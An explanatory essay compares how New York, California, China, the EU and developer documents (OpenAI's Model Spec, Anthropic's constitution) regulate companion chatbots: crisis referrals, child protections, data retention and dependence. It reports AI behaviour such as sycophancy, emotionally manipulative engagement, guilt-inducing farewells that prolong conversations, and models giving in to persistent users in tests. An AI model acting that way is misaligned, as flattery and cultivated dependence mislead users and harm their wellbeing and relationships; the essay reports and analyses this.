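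New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is similar but requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts as well as responding to them. It defines companions as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask about users' feelings unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law uses these features to decide which systems to regulate, but doesn't ban them.

A mistaken referral to a hotline annoys the user for a few seconds. China's requirement that companies contact someone else can do more harm if the inference is wrong, or if the emergency contact is part of the problem. A teenager who is afraid of her father may not want a company to phone him. But people in the worst danger are often the least likely to ring a hotline. The Measures limit false alarms by reserving outside contact for clear danger to life and serious financial loss, but users who know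 about the rule may hide what they feel.

California and China both give children more protection than adults. In California, if an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and by default suggest a break at least every three hours. The operator must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for that user. China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, and requires parental consent for other companion services for children under 14. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. This gives parents a good deal of information, including things some children told the chatbot because they didn't want to tell their parents.

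A range of other American states followed in 2026 with similar laws on disclosure and user safety, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft rules with the New York and California laws. In Xin's account, the American laws let adults decide how close they get to a machine and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people.

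### What a company may keep

Few of these rules limit how long a chatbot remembers what someone felt. China's Measures come closest. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history, and a provider may share it with others only if the law allows this or the user clearly agrees. Providers also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. This would probably cover a message about a panic attack, but it might not cover even a hundred messages about a dull marriage. The draft would have required consent for training on any conversation, so the final version lets companies train on far more material without consent.

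In Europe, general data protection law governs stored conversations and gives extra protection to health information. That includes a label such as "probably depressed", even if a model inferred it. Emotional labels that aren't health information, such as "resents the landlord", get only the ordinary protection.

### Rules against cultivating dependence

The rules on what companies may aim for apply more directly to flattery and dependence. China forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace people's social lives, control their minds or induce addiction. A company can still cause these harms without setting such a goal, for example by using return visits as a training signal. A separate article partly addresses this by banning excessive pandering that makes users emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real relationships, apparently even if no one planned it.

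The Measures also require a chatbot to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid it to prolong the conversation to delay them. That would outlaw many of the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. When a provider discovers signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently that the replies come from an AI. All users also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. These reminders are based on the assumption that people become dependent because they lose track of time or forget that they are talking to a machine, but many attached users do neither.

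China's fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health and no other law sets the penalty. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

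The July 2025 version of California's chatbot bill, summarised in the Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. Legislators dropped that requirement from the law they passed. A chatbot in California may have to give a suicidal user a hotline number, but this law still allows its operator to train it to keep that user talking.

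The EU has no equivalent rule on engagement, but its ban on manipulation applies to text as well as to bodily signals. The ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A tenant facing eviction might qualify, but it is less clear whether someone who is only lonely would.

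The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies if a system has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* points out that a company can therefore break the law without intending to, and that the ban covers general-purpose models as well as therapy chatbots. This avoids having to prove a machine's intent, but someone still has to prove significant harm. When a person slowly withdraws from their friends over a year, it is hard to show how much the chatbot contributed.

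### What developers tell their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, says that models should help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. A section on people's ties to the wider world, added in October 2025, discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Under these rules, a model can still listen sympathetically to a lonely user.

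Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

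Both documents limit what a model expresses and aims for, but not how much it understands. They also rely on judgement where laws use thresholds. A timer can check whether two hours have passed, but it takes judgement to decide whether a user would be glad, on reflection, to have spent those hours talking to Claude.

The models follow these rules only partly. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Its newer GPT-6 Astra still gave in to some persistent users in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, but rarely did so once the researchers told it to put accuracy first. The model could evidently follow the rule much more closely than it did by default.

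Rules about reliance are harder to check from transcripts. Until companies publish the results of long trials, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept its promise not to encourage dependence. People can sue under SB 243, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* notes, but users can't sue a company merely for falling short of its own constitution.

### The despairing employee

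Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the office chatbot to finish a spreadsheet and adds that she can't see the point of anything any more. The chatbot infers from her words that she may be in despair. She might be suicidal, or she might only be frustrated with the task. That evening, she writes much the same thing to a companion app on her phone.

| Rules | The office chatbot reads her words | Office software hears despair in her voice | Her companion app reads her words |
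|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The emotion ban doesn't apply | Illegal, unless a narrow medical or safety exception applies | No specific duty to notice |
| China's Measures | Probably don't apply | Probably don't apply | Must respond to extreme distress, and contact someone if her life is clearly in danger |
| California's SB 243 | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Must refer her to a crisis service if she expresses suicidal thoughts |
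| Anthropic's constitution, if the system runs on Claude | Must give safety information if her life is at risk | The same | The same |

None of the three laws clearly requires the office chatbot to help her. SB 243 excludes tools that businesses use only for purposes such as productivity, and China excludes work assistants. These exclusions make sense for software that never discusses feelings, but people also tell chatbots other than companion apps that they are in despair. If the office chatbot runs on Claude, Anthropic's voluntary rules protect her better than the law does. They require the chatbot to point her to emergency services or basic safety information when her life is at risk, even if her employer has limited it to discussing spreadsheets.

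The laws conflict most sharply over voice. A multinational might give its staff a talking wellbeing companion and also sell it to the public in China. There, it must identify users in serious danger and respond. But if the companion infers despair from the voice of an employee in Lyon, the company may be breaking European law. It could argue that the safety exception applies because a life is at stake, but the Commission has ruled out general monitoring for depression. A version that only reads text could detect despair in both places without breaking the European ban.

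Who finds out how the clerk feels matters more to her than whether the chatbot understood her. She loses very little privacy if it asks whether she is safe and gives her a number to call, but she could lose a promotion if it adds her name to a list for her manager. The EU's ban on workplace emotion recognition would stop her employer from compiling that list from employees' voices, but not from their messages. To challenge a list based on messages, she would have to find out that it existed and rely on data protection law.
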